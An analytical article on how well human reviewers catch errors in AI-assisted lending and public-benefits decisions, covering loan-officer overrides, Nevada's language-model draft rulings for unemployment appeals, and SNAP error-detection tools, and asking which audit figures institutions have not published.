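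Suppose an officer approves a loan of 160,000 yuan at 15% after the AI recommended 120,000 at 18%. If the borrower uses the full amount for a year and repays it, the lender earns 24,000 yuan, compared with 21,600 on the AI's terms. The officer's contribution is the difference as a share of the 160,000 yuan loan, or +1.5%. If the borrower defaults without paying interest and the lender loses half the principal, the loss is 80,000 yuan, compared with 60,000 on the AI's terms, and the contribution is −12.5%. Lending more therefore increases the loss from a default by much more than it increases the earnings from a repaid loan.

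Whether the officers helped on average depends on the interest rate the researchers assume for loans the AI would have denied. When they used the AI's recommended rate, the officers' average contribution was −0.5%. In slides from May 2026, Chen and colleagues instead used the lender's average rate from the previous month. The average contribution rose to +0.2%, and the officers' contributions were positive for 57% of loans. Because the sign changes with this one assumption, the averages are weak evidence that officers either help or hurt overall.

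The differences between loans are more informative. The slides report how the officers' contribution varied with the circumstances of the decision.

| Circumstance | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 points |
| Officer's notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 points |
| Officer and borrower share a hometown | −1.00 points |
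| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 points |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 points |
| Officer decides during the busiest hours | −0.23 points |

Officers seem to have helped when they learned facts the AI lacked, for example that a food processor's son was willing to share the interest payments. They did worse when they had a reason to be lenient. The hometown result is fairly credible because officers could not pick their applicants.

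Chen and colleagues interpret the result for borrowers with several loans as "algorithm aversion," a reluctance to trust software even when it is better. But these borrowers may also default more often. Officers usually lent more than the AI recommended, so each default would lower their measured contribution whether or not they trusted the software. Each of these factors alone explains only about 1% to 2% of the variation between loans, even with adjustments for month, industry and officer.

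In July 2024 the company began evaluating officers on defaults as well as the number of approvals. The hometown effect shrank from −1.57 to −0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant. However, the effect of lagging behind colleagues grew from −0.60 to −0.94 points, and deciding during busy hours began to have an effect. The new policy applied to all officers at once, so something else that changed that summer could explain part of these changes.

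### Loans missing from the comparison

The study includes only loans that officers approved, so it omits applications that the AI recommended approving but an officer refused. Nobody can tell from the study whether those refusals prevented defaults or turned away good borrowers. The researchers also dropped about 6,800 loans that had not yet matured, which may include many of the longest-term loans.

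The method also provides little evidence about officers' decisions to approve loans that the AI would have denied, so the estimates are a better guide to how officers set the size and price of loans. In the example of the default, following a recommendation to deny would have saved the lender the whole 80,000 yuan. The researchers instead assumed that the lender would have lost money under the AI's plan too. The error is reversed when the borrower repays, because a denial would have earned nothing. The researchers did find that loans the AI would have denied earned less than loans that both the AI and the officer approved.

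Comparing profits across the company's three periods would not settle the question either, because the interest cap, the competition and the customers had all changed. The officers had changed too. When the company went back to using them in 2023, it hired new ones from other lenders.

### Overriding an accurate algorithm

In the ASU News article *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University described a field experiment on loan decisions. The underlying study is *The Power of Disagreement*, in *Management Science*. The AI appears to have been a predictive model. The article introduces the experiment as one that encouraged loan officers to question AI recommendations, but Lu says more specifically that some evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation and others could not.

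Seeing the factors made evaluators' overrides more accurate without substantially increasing how often they disagreed with the algorithm. The algorithm was usually right, and the gains came from a few cases. Evaluators helped most when the factors seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

According to Lu, people working with the algorithm rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones. Lu gave no figures for the size of the effect, so it is hard to compare with the results of the experiments on simulated advice.

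In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a related field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and machine-generated explanations, and the combination also reduced gender bias. These results are more favorable to explanations than those of the MIT Solve study, in which GPT-4's written reasons led evaluators to reject good proposals. One possible reason is that an evaluator can check a list of factors against the file, whereas GPT-4's explanations were arguments for a judgment that nothing in the file could prove.

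### The trial of an AI assistant at a bank

A trial that would test a language model more directly has no published results. The July 2025 registry entry for *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) describes a plan to train "popular general AI models," presumably language models, on a bank's past loans and give the resulting assistant to some of the bank's loan officers. The plan covers 5,000 applications and 200 officers, half of whom would work without the assistant while the rest use one of two versions. The officers were due to stop using the assistant in September 2026, and the trial was due to end in September 2027.

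The researchers plan to record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final decision for each application, so they should be able to report how often officers followed the AI's advice when it was right and when it was wrong. But the main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, and neither would show whether the AI led officers to refuse people who would have repaid.

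### Traffic lights in German consumer lending

How a lender sorts its files partly determines where reviewers direct their attention. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, interviewed 19 experts about German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The interviewees said the banks' recommendation systems used rules set by management, not machine learning. Some employees who used the software still called it AI.

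The software shows a green light for applications that staff should generally approve and a red light for those they should reject. When the result is unclear, it shows a yellow light, and the loan officer must ask a risk analyst to review the case. The analyst can consider other information and decide largely independently of the software.

Staff can also bypass the software. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would easily cover those ten months, but the system treated him as having no income. Another interviewee recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave that staff had to process by hand. Human judgment could also hurt customers. One credit department turned down a sound business because another borrower in the same industry had once defaulted.

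Under this arrangement, uncertain cases get the most human attention. An applicant who wrongly gets a red light depends on someone at the front desk noticing that the form left out something important. The interviews show that staff have the authority to correct such mistakes, but not how often they do so or how often their corrections are right.

### From a hearing to a draft ruling in Nevada

Nevada's unemployment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, uses a language model for appeals much like that of the warehouse worker who quit over night shifts. A referee first holds a hearing on Zoom, where the claimant and the employer can give evidence. Software then transcribes the hearing and sends the transcript and the case documents to the model.

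Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the system's design in September 2024. The system runs on Google's cloud service and searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals. It then drafts a ruling that recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. If the referee agrees with the draft, they sign and issue the ruling. Otherwise, the referee revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy.

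Investigating every disagreement would give the department a good record of the model's mistakes, but it could also make a busy referee reluctant to disagree. The department planned for a committee to meet weekly during development and quarterly after launch to look for bias and "hallucinations" (false statements presented as fact).

### The delays and the 90% requirement

Nevada began working with Google in September 2023. In mid-2024, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that the department hoped to start using the tool that summer. An official said referees took an average of three hours to review a hearing and write a decision, while the AI could issue a ruling within five minutes.

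State officials approved the contract in August 2024, but the tool was still not in use in March 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The department blamed the tool's disappointing accuracy. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said it had fixed both problems. By then, the total price had reached $2.6 million, and the state had spent about $1.1 million of it.

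The contract required a success rate of 90%, measured as the share of the tool's decisions that state workers judged correct. At exactly that rate, 100 of every 1,000 draft rulings would be wrong. If referees caught half of them, 50 claimants or employers would still receive a wrong decision.

How much the 90% means also depends on the number and mix of cases the department used to test the tool. If it used 50 old appeals and the tool got 45 right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If referees had denied benefits in 70% of the test appeals, a program that always recommended denial would match them 70% of the time. A draft can also reach the right result while citing the wrong law or inventing a fact, so a success rate alone doesn't show that the reasons are sound.

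### Claims made before the launch

The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation reported large improvements well before it began using the tool. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the state estimated that the process had become four times faster. In an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department claimed that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75% and "significantly improved" consistency. The department was still testing the tool on old appeals when these claims were made, so they can't show how long real claimants waited. The award entry includes no error rate and doesn't explain how the department measured consistency.

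The tool also accounts for little of the reduction in Nevada's appeals backlog. Sewell told Gizmodo that the department had cut pending appeals from more than 40,000 to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, about a year and a half before the tool launched.

*Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, 2026) reports that the department was using the tool by September 2026. State senator Dina Neal said nobody had reviewed cases in which the tool might have failed or staff might have deferred to it. Another senator, Edgar Flores, said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and could not reach a person during appeals. These reports deserve investigation, but they don't establish that the tool was responsible.

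### What a referee can check in 30 minutes

The five-minute figure excludes human review, which a department spokesperson told The Nevada Independent could add 10 to 30 minutes. The department estimates that a simple ruling takes about 15 minutes to write from scratch, so the tool would save no time on such a case, even with the shortest review. But it would cut a three-hour case to 35 minutes, even with the longest review.

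Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, told Gizmodo that the tool saves time only if the review is "very cursory." That seems right for simple cases but less certain for long ones, where the time saved depends on what the referee has to reread. For example, a referee reviewing a 1,500-word draft ruling might have to check three cited provisions of law and compare eight findings of fact with six exhibits.

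| Check | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Read the draft | 6 minutes |
| Look up the three provisions | 6 minutes |
| Find the testimony behind each finding | 12 minutes |
| Compare the six exhibits with the draft | 6 minutes |

On these assumptions, the four checks take the full 30 minutes. In 10 minutes, the referee could read the draft and look up two of the provisions. This might catch a wrong law, but would probably miss an overlooked document, the other problem that the department found in testing. In the Route Fifty article, an official suggested that the referee's check would take only three to five minutes, which is too short even to read this draft carefully.

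None of these estimates leaves time to reread the hearing transcript. An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or 36 minutes of reading, and some Nevada hearings last up to five hours. The department's best answer is that the referee conducted the hearing and knows what people said. In the warehouse worker's case, a referee who heard him testify that he had asked to return to days could notice that the draft left it out. But that depends on the referee's memory, and referees have up to 30 days to issue a decision. Recording a provisional result and the key evidence right after the hearing would make such an omission easier to catch.

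An error the referee misses may be hard to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If a model invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, a court may have to let the ruling stand.

Critics have also questioned whether referees will feel free to disagree with the tool. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argued that a referee who often rejects its drafts will seem to be slowing down a process designed for speed. This prediction is plausible for an office under pressure, but there is no published data from Nevada to test it.

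### The Los Angeles caseworker chatbot

A pilot in Los Angeles County measured how much caseworkers used a language model chatbot, but not how it affected their clients. The company Nava built the chatbot, which uses approved documents to answer questions about benefit rules and links to its sources. Caseworkers use it to advise people applying for benefits, so it does not recommend whether an agency should approve a claim. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week evaluation with 61 caseworkers at six organizations.

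About 65% of the caseworkers who had access to the chatbot used it. They submitted an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and usage fell over time. Sites that handled quick intakes used it more than sites that worked with the same clients for long periods. Results on whether it made the job less of a burden were inconclusive because the sample was small and many participants did not complete the final survey.

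The evaluation's summary also reports that the chatbot would improve caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40%. That figure comes from the separate experiment, in which simulated suggestions appeared automatically, whereas caseworkers in the pilot had to ask for them. Even an accurate chatbot can't prevent many mistakes if people consult it once a week. The pilot also did not measure whether clients received the right advice or the benefits they were due.

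### Veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs also uses software to help process benefit claims. In July 2026, its officials said that AI would not replace the people who process them (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees had reported that claims processing technologies were producing incorrect information. Her remark is a reason to audit the systems, but it is a secondhand complaint about unspecified technology and does not show how common the errors are.

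### Looking for errors in food assistance cases

States with high payment error rates in SNAP will soon have to cover part of the cost of benefits, which gives states a strong financial reason to use AI on SNAP cases. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought or built tools to find likely mistakes, and that Florida lawmakers have approved $4 million for one. The three states say that caseworkers still decide who is eligible.

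Michigan's tool combines AI of an unspecified type with fixed rules, and checks cases before the state approves them. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $8.60 per case. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags correct cases. Nevada's tool, which is separate from its appeals system, is a predictive model that gives potential errors a risk score. The vendor, SAS, reported that the tool helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says the tool has not led to wrongful denials or delays, but has given no figures to support this.

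Both tools look for errors in cases that staff are about to approve or have already approved. A state could lower its official error rate by demanding more documents from everyone the software flags. Some eligible families might then give up, and the official rate would not count them.

In its first two years, an older automated system called MiDAS led Michigan to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings and determined that 93% of those cases did not involve fraud.

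Chohlas-Wood (2026) argues for adding language models to these checks in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. The study simulates two ways to choose what experienced staff recheck before a state pays benefits. A predictive model can rank cases by risk, but staff must then search each one for a mistake. A language model could compare the documents with the caseworker's entries and point to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. In the simulation, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with a language model's flags.

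The result comes from a simulation, and no agency has tested the combined system. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the language model flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags are real errors. Chohlas-Wood also assumes that staff take five minutes to check a flag and correct 80% of the real errors they check. Staff would then check 12 flags an hour and correct about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). If only 20% of the flags were real errors, they would correct about 1.9.

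Staff searching without flags spend 10 minutes on each part of a case and find half the errors. If one part in ten contains an error, they would correct about 0.3 errors an hour. Flags could therefore be useful even if most were wrong, which fits Chohlas-Wood's finding that their advantage holds under a wide range of assumptions. But each false flag can also delay a family's benefits. Generative AI's ability to find SNAP payment errors is largely unproven, according to the study.

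### Figures that institutions have not published

Several missing figures would show whether review protects people in these systems.

| Missing figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Nevada referees' overrides, split between drafts that favored and opposed the claimant | Whether referees correct wrongful denials as readily as wrongful awards |
| Errors in a random sample of signed Nevada rulings | How many mistakes get past the referee |
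| Errors in rulings that referees wrote without the tool | Whether the new process is better than the old one |
| Minutes that referees spend on each draft | Whether the promised 10 to 30 minutes of review takes place |
| Reversals on further appeal, before and after the launch | Whether more rulings fail under outside scrutiny |
| False flags in SNAP cases, and what happened to those households | How many eligible families faced delays or gave up |
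| Repayment by applicants whom the Chinese lender's AI would have approved but officers refused | Whether officers' refusals prevented losses |

Reversals are the easiest of these to misread, because many claimants never take a case further and Nevada's courts generally defer to referees on the facts. There could be many factual errors even if few decisions are reversed. The lender could learn about the applicants its officers refused only by approving some of them, perhaps with small loans.

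Nevada could probably produce the override figures quickly. If the department has investigated every disagreement between a referee and the tool, as Sewell said it would, it already has a list of them. Neal wants an audit if agencies say everything is fine. Lawmakers plan to consider a bill on state agencies' use of AI in the session that begins on February 1, 2027.
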